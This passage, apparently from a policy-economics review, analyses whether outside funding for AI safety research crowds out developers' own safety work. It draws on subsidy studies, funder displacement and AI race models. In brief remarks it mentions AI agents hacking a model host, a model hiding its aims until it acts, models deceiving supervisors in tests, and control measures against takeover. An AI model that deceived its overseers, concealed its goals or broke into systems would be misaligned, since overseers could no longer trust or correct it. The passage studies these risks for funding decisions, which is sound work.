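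In an invented example, the target is 60 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider uses 400 data points, they count as 20, and each agency adds 40 of its own. If the provider uses 900 points, they count as 30, and each agency adds only 30, so the chatbots are no safer. At 3,600 points the agencies stop collecting data, and more work by the provider makes the chatbots safer only beyond that point.

Who should receive a subsidy therefore depends on who would pay for the next data point. While the agencies are still collecting data, a small subsidy to the provider leads the agencies to collect less and leaves safety unchanged. A subsidy to the agencies raises their data target. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, covering 36 percent of the agencies' data costs raises the target from 60 to 75. Once the agencies have stopped collecting, a subsidy to the provider is the one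 that improves safety.

A subsidy to the provider may still be worthwhile while the agencies are collecting data. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry, because it bargains with each customer separately and its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to them. All the agencies might gain by jointly paying the provider to do more training, but the bargaining does not produce such a deal. A subsidy could pay for that training and spare the agencies duplicated effort.

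Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers only lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data increase. Developers in the model invest in data and training by existing methods, not in research to discover new ones. The model therefore explains how crowding out can work for safety that paying customers want, but it gives no estimate of crowding out in research on losing control of AI systems.

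Results also depend on the details of the cost function. Tsoy notes that weak safety regulation could reduce safety in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which used a different cost function and did not directly model competition among customers. This effect does not appear in Tsoy's model.

### Commercial incentives and visible incidents

In September 2026 an argument circulated among people who fund AI safety that extends this reasoning to the whole field. It describes two mechanisms that pull safety effort back toward a certain level after outsiders add to it. One depends on commercial incentives:

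1. Safety research helps a developer commercially. It protects the brand and prevents harm that would bring lawsuits or regulation.
2. A developer therefore pays for safety research until another pound spent on it earns no more than another pound spent on capability research.
3. Outside research that serves the same commercial purposes reduces what the developer gains from its next pound of safety spending.
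4. The developer spends less, and total safety effort returns to roughly its old level.

On this view, a grant for making chatbots refuse harmful requests achieves almost nothing, because developers would have done the work anyway. Published results can save money at every company that uses them, as in the case of the three developers, and the grant may do harm if developers spend the savings on capability research. Under this argument, the harm is slight because developers' safety budgets are small.

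The other mechanism depends on incidents that people can see:

1. Visible failures of AI systems make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks.
2. Greater awareness leads to more safety effort, including regulation.
3. More safety effort leads to fewer visible failures, so awareness fades and effort falls again.
4. Outside work that prevents visible failures therefore replaces effort that those failures would have prompted.

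Crowding out can cancel the effect of safety research even if no developer would have done that research. In the main example, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and developers afterwards had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. Safety effort settles at the level people think is adequate given the failures they have seen, and proponents do not claim that this level is safe. A model that hides its aims produces no visible failures until it acts on them.

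Neither mechanism applies to some kinds of work. Developers have little commercial reason to fund research that is useful only against extreme risks, ambitious alignment methods that would help only with much more capable systems, or research on how to verify an AI treaty. Such work also does little to reduce today's incidents. Proponents also recommend funding policy advocacy, because advocates with a plan ready can use an incident to get it passed into law.

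They make a different exception for control measures, which are safeguards meant to stop a misaligned model from doing serious damage. These measures become essential once models could take over the world without them. Before that point, by this reasoning, they might even be slightly harmful, because they could prevent a large but survivable incident that might have persuaded governments to agree on a treaty.

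The more strongly people respond to incidents, the more of a subsidy the incident mechanism cancels. Suppose there would be 100 incidents a year without any safety work, and each unit of safety work prevents one. If developers and governments supply one unit of safety work for every incident they see, they supply 50 units and see 50 incidents. An outside programme of 20 units reduces their own effort to 40, so total safety work rises by 10 and k is 0.5. If they supply four units per incident, the same programme lowers their effort from 80 to 64, so total safety work rises by only 4. The programme adds nothing only if they keep increasing their effort until incidents fall to a fixed number they will tolerate. The "mostly useless" claim therefore assumes that people respond very strongly, and one incident cannot establish how strongly they usually respond.

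Budgets, hiring and laws also respond to incidents with a delay, and a government may do too little or too much when it acts. Until others adjust, outside work is additional. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced stage of AI development lasts 18 months, so a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after it was most needed. Proponents acknowledge that the adjustment is uneven, but delays weaken their conclusion more than they allow. If most of the danger comes in a short period, it matters little that safety effort would eventually have returned to the same level.

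Another objection is that outside work may be more useful than the work it displaces. A developer trying to satisfy customers may suppress a visible symptom without fixing its cause, while an outside team may look for the cause. If 20 units of outside work displace 20 units of commercial work that is half as useful against catastrophic risk, the net gain is worth 10 units of outside work, even though displacement is one for one (k = 1). Proponents of the crowding-out argument partly accept this and want people who care about extreme risks to do the work inside companies.

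The size of any difference in quality is a matter of opinion. In a discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one participant argued that alignment needs focused attention and that researchers pursuing other goals will probably not help much with its core problems. The participant guessed that researchers linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, produced about 70 percent of the value of safety work. If that guess is roughly right, counting projects or pounds spent could miss most of the difference in value between groups' work.

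According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies increasingly do the research on making models safe themselves. That gives outside researchers more company work to displace, but some of the displacement may be welcome. A developer has a stake in the result when it tests its own model. If a university takes over the test, the public gets a more independent answer from the same amount of testing.

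The claim that preventing incidents could be harmful needs the most support. An incident has victims, and nobody can guarantee that it will be small or that the response will be good. Suppose an incident would cause £100 million of damage and has a 5 percent chance of prompting rules that save £1 billion. The expected benefit is £50 million, which is less than the damage, so preventing the incident is better. With a 20 percent chance, the expected benefit is £200 million, and preventing the incident does more harm than good. The conclusion depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate.

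Researchers can also raise awareness without waiting for an incident, by showing in a controlled test that a model will break into systems or deceive its supervisors, and publishing the results. If the demonstration persuades developers and governments to do more, outside research has crowded in safety effort. Proponents value such demonstrations but worry that early ones could lead developers to fix problems before they become visible enough to move governments.

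### Displacement among funders

Funders can crowd each other out even if developers change nothing. If a small foundation drops a planned £1 million gift to Resolution because of Coefficient Giving's much larger grant, the loss to safety research depends on where the £1 million goes instead.

Suppose a new funder spends 30 units on a safety project that another funder would have supported. If the other funder spends its 30 units on a safety project that is 80 percent as good, the new funder has added the equivalent of 24 units of safety work. If the other funder gives the money to a cause outside AI, the new funder has added no safety work. The amount added therefore depends heavily on the quality of the next project in line. The Alignment Project had far more applicants than awards, so a displaced donor would have many other projects to consider, but the number of applicants is weak evidence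 of their quality.

Displacement can also spread from one field to another. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Itaya in which contributors to different public goods are linked by someone who contributes to both. Suppose one foundation funds only interpretability, while another funds interpretability and evaluation. A government then puts 10 units into evaluation. The foundation that funds both may move 10 units from evaluation to interpretability, and the interpretability foundation may respond by moving 10 units to malaria prevention. Total support for AI safety is then the same as before. An analyst who asked only evaluation's former funders would find their money still going to safety research and miss the displacement, because the foundation that cut its safety funding had never funded evaluation.

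Funders may also hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. Ley analyses a case in which one contributor commits first, knowing how the other will respond. Suppose funder A values safety research at 80 ln S, funder B values it at 60 ln S, and both pay 1 per unit. If they decide at the same time, A pays for 80 units and B for none. But if A can first commit to giving nothing, B will pay for 60 units. A prefers to commit because it saves 80 and loses research it values at only about 23. Total safety research then falls from 80 units to 60. The commitment works only if B believes that A will not step in later, which is harder to believe when A has a long record of rescuing underfunded safety projects.

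## Evidence on crowding out from other subsidized fields and from AI developers

In the models so far, the crowding-out rate k ranges from below zero to 3, depending on the assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI safety research. The closest evidence comes from government funding of company research, which economists have studied since the 1950s.

In these studies, "additionality" usually means that a company spends more of its own money on research once it has a grant. If the company's own spending doesn't change, the result counts as "no effect", even though all the research the grant pays for is new. That result corresponds to k = 0, which most safety funders would welcome.

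### Research subsidies to companies

David, Hall and Toole (1999) collected 33 sets of results in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* and found them so mixed that they declined to name a typical effect. Eleven showed net substitution, meaning that private research spending fell when public funding rose. Substitution appeared in 9 of the 19 studies of individual companies or their divisions, but only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

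The company-level results are probably the better guide. When a field becomes promising, governments and companies both put more money into it, so public and private totals for an industry rise together even if neither caused the other. Comparisons between companies have similar problems. In one study that David and colleagues review, the economist Frank Lichtenberg found that companies with more public contracts also spent more of their own money on research. When he followed the same companies over time, they tended to spend less of their own money as their public contracts grew.

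Two studies of one American programme show how much findings on crowding out depend on the method and the recipient. The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) requires federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for small companies. Companies that already do a lot of research win more awards, so a simple comparison of winners and losers would overstate the programme's effect. To address this, Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, estimated the effect of awards using the size of the agency budgets open to each company, which affects how many awards it wins but not how much research it wants to do.

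Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle* uses data on 513 companies, but only the 81 publicly traded ones had to disclose their research spending. Among those 81, each award of about $500,000 was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the company's own research spending, so k was slightly above 1. The estimate is imprecise: its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of less than $100,000 to one of nearly $1 million, which rules out k = 0 but not k = 0.2.

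*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied the Department of Energy's part of the same programme. The department ranks its applicants, and companies just above the funding line should closely resemble those just below it, apart from the grant. An early award, usually about $150,000, led to more patents and revenue. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that the award also raised a company's chance of attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent.

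The larger awards that followed, of about $1 million, had almost no effect beyond a small increase in patents. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell explains that almost 40 percent of the early winners did not apply for a larger award, and many of those companies had already raised venture capital. Howell's main outcomes were investment, patents and revenue, not companies' own research spending, so the results do not directly contradict Wallsten's. Howell also found signs of crowding out among larger companies that won many awards.

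Defence budgets offer another test because they change with wars and elections, not with any one company's research plans. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used national changes in defence research, and each industry's usual share of it, to predict how much public research money the industry would gain. Among about 12,500 French companies, an extra euro of public money led to about €0.85 of extra private research. The margin of error is again wide, from a loss of about €0.10 to a gain of about €1.80.

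For industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they estimated that a 10 percent rise in public research money increases private research by about 5.2 percent. At average spending levels, this works out at $6 of private research per public dollar. The dollar figure depends heavily on how much each side already spends:

Extra private research per public dollar = 0.518 × (private research ÷ public research)

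In American aerospace, companies spent about $5.3 billion of their own money on research in 2002 and the government spent $4.3 billion, so the same formula gives only 64 cents. In an industry with a hundred private dollars for every public one, it would give $52, which is hard to believe. The percentage may be a fair average for the industries studied, but applying it to an AI developer that receives almost no public research money would be a mistake.

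Companies might also do more research because they expect military orders. Moretti and colleagues found that military pay and purchases unrelated to research did not predict private research spending, which makes this explanation less likely.

*The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022), a more recent meta-analysis, pools 347 estimates of the effect of subsidies from 25 studies. Only 8.4 percent of the estimates show statistically significant crowding out. After correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish significant results, Dimos and colleagues find that an extra dollar of support leads to about 7.5 cents of extra private research. They add that most of the studies were too small to detect an effect of that size, so a single study that finds "no effect" could easily have missed some crowding out.

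| Study | Recipients | Change in private research per extra unit of subsidy | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsten | 81 publicly traded companies in the SBIR data | −1.06 | 1.06 |
| Dimos and colleagues | Companies in 25 studies | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Moretti and colleagues | French companies | +0.85 | −0.85 |
| Moretti and colleagues | OECD industries, at average spending | +6 | −6 |

If a government spends £10 million, the first estimate implies slightly less research in total than before, and the second implies about £10.75 million more. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews roughly twenty years of studies and concludes, more optimistically than the meta-analysis, that subsidies and tax credits both crowd in private research. But it is a narrative review that does not statistically correct for publication bias, and the estimate by Dimos and colleagues shrank to a few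 cents after such a correction. The safest reading is that k is close to zero for an average company.

### Why the results differ

David and colleagues describe a company that ranks its possible research projects by expected return and carries out those with a higher return than the rate it pays to raise money. Suppose four projects each cost £1 million and have expected returns of 30, 20, 12 and 8 percent. A company that can raise as much money as it likes at 10 percent carries out the first three.

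If the government pays for the 20 percent project, the company saves £1 million and total research stays the same, so k is 1. If it pays for the 8 percent project instead, the company still pays for the other three, so k is 0. For a company with good access to money, k therefore depends entirely on whether the official picks a project that would have gone ahead anyway.

Now suppose the company has only £1 million and cannot borrow, so it does only the 30 percent project. If the government pays for that project, the company spends its own £1 million on the 20 percent project, and total research doubles. The subsidy adds its full value even though the official picked a project the company would have done anyway. If the grant also leads an investor to put in another £1 million, the company does a third project and k is −1. This fits Howell's finding that early grants helped cash-short companies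 most.

Officials often have reasons to pick projects that private investors would have funded anyway. SBIR's rules told managers to choose proposals for technical merit and commercial promise, as a private investor would. When the Defense Department's projects reached the market less often than other agencies', government auditors asked whether the department should emphasize commercial success more. Wallsten objects that a high success rate may only mean that the department had started funding less risky projects. A safety funder that judges its grants by how quickly developers adopt the results will have the same problem, because developers are quickest to adopt work they were about to do themselves.

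Company size matters partly because large companies can usually raise money. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* found, in data on 43,650 British firms, that subsidies were less likely to increase private research at larger, older and more research-intensive firms, which received over 85 percent of the money. *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (2023) compared Czech projects just above and below a funding line. Small and medium-sized firms did about 2.5 crowns of extra research for each crown of subsidy. Large firms showed no clear increase. They mainly moved money from running costs, such as pay, into equipment, and reversed the change when the subsidy ended.

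Some evidence on company size points the other way. In 1957 the economists David Blank and George Stigler, using their most reliable data, found that American companies with more than 5,000 employees did more private research when they had government contracts. In the French data, large companies also seem to respond better than small ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

The form of the grant can also matter. Norway gave electronics companies grants on condition that they paid half of a project's cost. According to the economists Tor Jakob Klette and Jarle Møen, whose work David and colleagues review, the companies took their half from their normal research budgets. The grants added research, but the matching requirement did not, at least at first. Research spending at the subsidized divisions later rose permanently. A developer that must match a safety grant could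 likewise pay its half with money it already planned to spend on safety work.

Companies' response to outside research can depend on who does it. Toole, who co-wrote the 1999 review, found that public basic research in medicine led American drug companies to do more research of their own, but only after six to eight years. Moretti and colleagues report that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad, whereas research by foreign companies had no effect or a negative one. They suggest this is because public research is more basic and more often published. If AI works similarly, a developer may be more likely to cut back its own safety research when a rival solves a safety problem than when a university publishes basic findings.

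### Researchers' pay and the price of chips

A subsidy can raise spending on research without raising the amount of research, because most research money pays salaries and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, and calculated that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, pay rose for the aeronautical and electrical engineers whom defence projects needed but not for civil and mining engineers, so a general rise in engineers' pay is an unlikely explanation.

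Suppose 1,000 safety researchers earn £300,000 each, and a new funder adds £60 million to the £300 million that their employers already spend. If the number of researchers grows by half a percent for each 1 percent rise in pay, pay rises to about £338,000 and there are 1,064 researchers. The new funder employs 177 of them. The old employers still spend £300 million but now employ only 887.

The funder employs 177 researchers and the old employers have 113 fewer than before, so k is about 0.64, although nobody has cut a budget. An economist who looked only at spending would conclude that k was zero. If the number of researchers instead grew by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in pay, there would be 1,128 researchers and k would be about 0.32.

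Safety research probably has both kinds of labour market. Few people have led an alignment team, and a large grant cannot quickly produce more of them. Many more machine-learning engineers could move into safety work, and if they leave capability research, the move also improves the balance between safety and capability work. Paying for training should therefore add more research in the long run than bidding for established researchers. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2000) makes a similar case about American science policy, arguing that the government subsidized companies' demand for scientists without considering whether universities would train enough of them.

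Goolsbee's result may not hold everywhere. In the OECD data, Moretti and colleagues found that public money was associated with a large rise in the number of research workers and a smaller rise in their pay, which suggests workers moved in from other industries or countries. AI safety could be closer to either case, depending on how specialised the work is.

When AI agents do the research, chips become the scarce input, and safety research is only a small part of the demand for chips. Under the split in Gan's reference case, a fixed supply of 1,000 units of compute would provide 500 for capability research, 50 for safety research and 450 for customers. If an outside funder buys 20 units for safety research and all other uses shrink in proportion, capability research loses 10 units, customers lose 9 and existing safety research loses 1, so k is only 0.05.

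Users may not cut back in proportion, though. When prices rise, those with the tightest budgets drop out first, and these could well be university groups and nonprofits that do safety research. If safety users gave up 10 of the 20 units, k would be 0.5. The people who supervise the agents would also remain scarce, so part of a subsidy could still go to raising their pay.

### Charities and universities

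Unlike companies, charities respond to grants by doing less fundraising. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), the economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne followed more than 8,000 American charities and found that a dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Almost all of the fall came from reduced fundraising, and little from donors choosing to give less because the government was already funding the work, as the theory of public goods predicts they would.

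For a safety nonprofit, this would mean that a £1 million grant raises its income by only about £250,000, plus what it saves on fundraising. The field as a whole could lose much less than the other £750,000, because donors the group stops approaching may give to another alignment group, and staff who wrote appeals can do more useful work. But if the group was the only one bringing in donors from outside the field, safety research loses most of that money.

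Howell and colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. Private companies made up part of the difference, under contracts that gave the companies more control over the results. The researchers then published less and were twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents. If AI developers became the main source of money for university safety groups, total funding could stay the same while other developers learned less from the research.

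### What developers have done

OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share of compute and had repeatedly turned down requests for more compute. Outsiders had no figures to check this against.

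In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness group as the group's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The group had advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had combined its existing safety teams with new staff in a single organisation that February.

Outside support grew over the same years. The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside alignment researchers that December. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025, and NVIDIA made a much larger promise of compute in 2026.

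The dates fit poorly with the idea that OpenAI cut back because others had begun funding safety research. OpenAI made its pledge three months after the British announcement, so its safety commitments at first grew alongside outside funding. Most of the large programmes started after OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team, so they could have influenced its earlier decisions only if it had expected them.

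Faster progress in AI could also explain both trends, since it worried governments and donors while making compute more valuable for products. Donors may even have given more because they saw developers closing safety teams. OpenAI also had a leadership dispute in November 2023, when its board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Closing a team is also a poor measure of lost research when its members continue similar work elsewhere in the company.

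A better test would need monthly records of compute and staff time for each type of safety research, starting well before the outside grants. Suppose a developer uses 20 units each on interpretability and robustness, and outsiders then add 10 units of interpretability work. A year later the developer uses 28 units on interpretability and 32 on robustness. Both have grown, but if interpretability would otherwise have kept pace with robustness, the developer is doing 4 fewer units of it. Dividing those 4 units by the 10 that outsiders added gives a k of 0.4.

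Even this could mislead, because if the developer moved 2 units from interpretability to robustness in response to the outside work, the gap would be 4 units although total safety research had not fallen. Records of internal requests for compute, including managers' reasons for refusing them, would help to distinguish these cases. So would the same records from several developers whose research overlaps with the outside work to different degrees. Anthropic's published compute figures cover a single week, so they can serve as a starting point for such a comparison but not as evidence that the company responded to outside work.

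### Which findings apply to frontier developers

Most studies of company subsidies measure total research, but a safety funder cares about safety research in particular. In the fungibility example, a gift of 20 units for safety raised the developer's total research by 20 units but its safety research by only 1.2. An economist who measured only the total would find no crowding out. The meta-analysis's reassuring average therefore gives little reason to think a developer will maintain its own safety budget.

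Studies of how recipients divide their research budgets are more relevant and less encouraging. Albert Link, in work that David and colleagues review, found that federal money led American manufacturers to do more research overall but to put a smaller share of their effort into basic research. The large Czech firms also moved money between categories. The foreign aid studies, which compare sectors within a government's budget, are closer still to the safety funder's problem, even though the aid recipients are governments.

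The findings on access to money mostly count against grants to developers. A company that can raise billions from investors will rarely abandon a good safety project because it lacks £1 million. A shortage of compute can limit its research, as a shortage of cash limits a small company's. Donated chips would then let it do more research in total, but the extra research may be on capabilities. Howell's results on early grants apply better to new, independent safety groups, which may find it easier to attract other donors once one funder has backed them.

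Rapid growth also hides crowding out, because a developer's safety budget can still rise after a grant even if it rises more slowly than it would have without one. Waiting for benefits to appear is riskier than it was for the drug companies, because Toole's six to eight years are several times longer than the 18 months that the most advanced stage of development takes in Gan's scenario.

There are also too few frontier developers for an average to be a useful guide. A government that subsidizes thousands of companies can accept full crowding out at some of them because others will do more than expected. A safety funder may be dealing with a single developer, where one manager's decision can determine the outcome. For a grant that pays such a company to do safety work already on its agenda, a k close to 1, as in Wallsten's study, is a prudent assumption. For an early grant to a small independent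 group, a k near zero is more reasonable, unless the group uses the money to hire people away from other safety teams.

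## How cheaper compute changes safety when developers compete

If a developer can fully offset a gift of safety compute, the gift works like a discount on all of its compute. The developer will probably do more safety and capability research, and its systems could end up safer or more dangerous. Its rivals may also change their plans. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this situation with developers that buy compute, race to build the most capable system, and all suffer if there is a disaster.

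### A race with a shared disaster

Each developer buys compute at a price r and splits it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Spending on performance is capability research under another name. The compute produces two things:

Performance: p = B × X_p^β

Odds of safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A developer has an s/(1 + s) chance of not causing a disaster, so odds of 4 to 1 (s = 4) mean an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of research. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results improve with compute. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the compute spent on performance doubles performance.

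The exponent θ measures how much harder systems become to make safe as they become more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer also does more safety research. If θ is negative, more capable systems are safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low for self-driving cars, because people are unlikely to buy one unless it is both capable and safe.

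A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of all the developers' performance added together, so two equally capable developers each have a 50 percent chance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone pays a cost d. With σ for the chance that nobody causes a disaster, a developer's expected payoff is:

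σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

If two developers each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, σ, the chance that both avoid one, is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. In another version of the model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Developers have a reason to sacrifice safety for performance in both versions, because more performance raises a developer's own chance of winning while its rivals share the added danger.

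### When more compute makes developers less safe

Putting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives:

s = (A/B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

Now multiply both kinds of compute by c. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds of safety by c^α, and the extra performance compute multiplies them by c^(−θβ). Together:

New odds of safety = c^(α − θβ) × old odds of safety

More compute therefore lowers safety when θβ is greater than α, that is, when θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds when identical developers choose how much compute to buy and how to split it, so cheaper compute makes them less safe if θ is above α/β and safer if it is below.

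Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer starts with odds of 4 to 1, and it doubles both kinds of compute.

| θ | α − θβ | New odds of safety | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.76 to 1 | 83% |
| 1 | 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 3.36 to 1 | 77% |

These figures show only the scaling step, which keeps the split between safety and performance compute fixed. In the solved equilibrium, a developer facing cheaper compute could change that split. For θ = 1.5, a developer that doubled its performance compute would need about 2.8 times as much safety compute to keep its odds at 4 to 1.

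Suppose that, in the full model, two identical developers would lose the prize in a disaster but suffer no further loss (d = 0). Each starts with 4-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster, and θ = 1.5. If the price of compute halves, each developer slightly more than doubles its safety compute and raises its performance compute by about 78 percent. Safety's share of its compute rises from 50 to 54 percent, but its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 80 to about 79 percent. With θ = 0.5, the same price cut raises that chance from 80 to about 82 percent.

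A funder who tracked only the amount of safety research, or its share of all research, would count the case with θ = 1.5 as a success, because both measures rise even though the danger grows.

The direction of the effect depends on numbers that are hard to measure. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments in which the performance of neural networks follows a formula like theirs, but much less evidence on how safety scales with compute. They cite a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models scaled similarly with model size. That result is mildly encouraging for everyday safety, but it offers little evidence on whether a developer could keep control of a system much more capable than its staff.

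### Whom to subsidize

A funder could also give only one developer a discount. In the model, a modest discount often lowers safety, for much the same reason as a general price cut. A very large discount raises safety, and as the developer's price approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent.

A very large discount helps because rivals can no longer compete. The favoured developer then doesn't need to put all its effort into staying ahead and can spend its cheap compute on safety. The rivals still have a reason to be careful, because this result assumes that a disaster harms everyone (d is above zero).

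The result also assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If the favoured developer wants the most capable system it can build, it may keep spending on performance after its rivals have fallen behind. The model also treats one company's unbeatable lead as harmless, though many governments would consider it a serious harm in itself.

For smaller discounts, the best recipient depends on how the developers differ. In one example, one developer is twice as productive at performance research as its rival, and the discount halves the recipient's price. If any developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the less productive developer is safer, because a wider gap would push that developer to spend less on safety. If θ is high, both are already reluctant to spend on safety, and helping the leader is safer because a bigger lead relieves some of the competitive pressure on it. If θ is very high,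 it is safest to give neither a discount.

Many funders would rather help the most cautious developer. Jensen and colleagues find that this can backfire if that developer is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals. Suppose one developer is more cautious because a disaster would harm it twice as much as its rival, and a funder gives it a discount on compute. The rival falls behind and moves compute from safety to performance to catch up. The cautious developer does more safety research, but perhaps not enough to make up for its rival's cuts.

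If the less cautious developer gets the discount instead, it gains a lead, which lets it spend more on safety. The cautious developer falls behind but gives up less safety to catch up than its rival would, because it has more to lose from a disaster. In one example, helping the less cautious developer is safer at every value of θ tested. In another, where safety research is ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, helping the cautious developer is safer when θ is high.

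A developer will also spend little on safety if it thinks safety is easy to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is very easy, it is better to help its more worried rival. This result does not hold if losing developers can cause a disaster too. The model also does not cover organisations that care only about safety, so it is not a reason to avoid funding a nonprofit that is not in the race.

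An experiment with people supports one step in this reasoning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. According to its title, falling behind drove unsafe choices. A company's board might behave differently because it has more at stake than a volunteer, but it also has more to lose by coming second.

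The scaling formula follows exactly from the model's assumptions, but Jensen and colleagues did not prove their claims about equilibrium. They solved the model on a computer for a limited set of values and accepted a claim if it held at every point they tested, so there could be exceptions between those points. The model also assumes that developers cannot enter or leave the race, although cheap compute might attract new ones and a huge subsidy to one company might drive others out.

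Compute is the only input in the model, so a shortage of safety researchers cannot stop a developer from using its extra chips for safety. In the model, developers also choose their spending once, at the same time, and know everything about one another. In practice, a rival may not learn about a subsidy until months later, when it is too late to change some of its plans.

Competition can also improve safety. In the supply-chain model described earlier, Tsoy finds that competition among the firms that buy a language model generally leads to more investment in safety. Those firms pay for accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model. This gives developers competing for their business a reason to be careful, which developers racing for a single prize don't have.

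### Safety advances that developers spend on performance

A free safety method can affect a developer much as cheap compute does. Suppose researchers discover an inexpensive way to align most AI systems and give it to every developer. A developer could use it to make its planned system safer, or to build a more capable system that would previously have been too dangerous, accepting about as much risk as before.

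Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Unlike crowding out, it can happen without a cut in safety research. A developer can keep its whole safety team and still offset the benefit of a safety advance by building a more dangerous system.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this behaviour. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains that risk compensation usually removes only some of the benefit of a safety measure, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. Competition between AI developers can remove all of it, because each wants to use the extra safety to get ahead of its rivals.

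Risk compensation can also occur when a developer has no rivals. Suppose a developer chooses a level of capability, C, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of available safety knowledge. The outcome is worth C + 10 to the developer if it avoids a catastrophe and zero if it doesn't, where 10 is the value of carrying on without advanced AI.

One more unit of capability raises the value of success by a fraction 1/(C + 10) and lowers the chance of success by a fraction 1/S. The developer chooses the level at which these are equal, C = S − 10. Suppose also that its current technology limits capability to 30.

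| Safety knowledge (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% |
| 80 | 30 | 69% |
| 160 | 30 | 83% |

Safety research raises the risk at first, because developers become willing to build a system that they would otherwise have judged too dangerous. Beyond 40 units of safety knowledge, the developer has reached its limit and cannot trade more safety for capability, so any further safety research lowers the risk.

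Modeling Cooperation describes a similar limit, which it calls a performance boundary. Small safety advances may have no effect on overall safety until developers reach the boundary. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, because such developers are already building the most capable systems they can. If developers are somewhat cautious, only large safety advances are sure to help. This assumes that the safety advance does not itself make more capable systems possible.

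The example is probably more pessimistic than most real cases. In the competition model, a safety advance can raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice. It is much easier to explain how part of the safety benefit could be lost.

A related paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), concludes that when states compete over a dangerous technology, safety improvements reliably reduce total risk only once the technology is already safe enough. The more hostile the states are to each other, the lower this required level of safety is. Bitter enemies already accept a lot of risk, so better safety gives them less reason to accept more. Less hostile states may respond to better safety by starting to use a technology they had been avoiding.

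How much this applies to today's developers depends on how much they are holding back. One participant in the discussion of *notes on risk compensation* guessed that safety concerns currently restrain them very little, so risk compensation should be weak. It could become strong if developers come to believe that their next system would bring enormous benefits if it worked and cause a catastrophe if it failed. A developer might then be delaying a launch specifically because it lacks a safety method, and publishing that method would lead it to go ahead.

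That would not necessarily be bad. If the method works well enough, a safe launch may be what the funder wanted. But a funder who estimates a safety method's benefit by applying it to today's systems will overestimate how much it reduces risk.

### Rewards that speed up safe developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a way to use the desire for speed to promote safety. In its race, safe development is slower and costs more than unsafe development, but a developer that wins unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever approach has been more successful.

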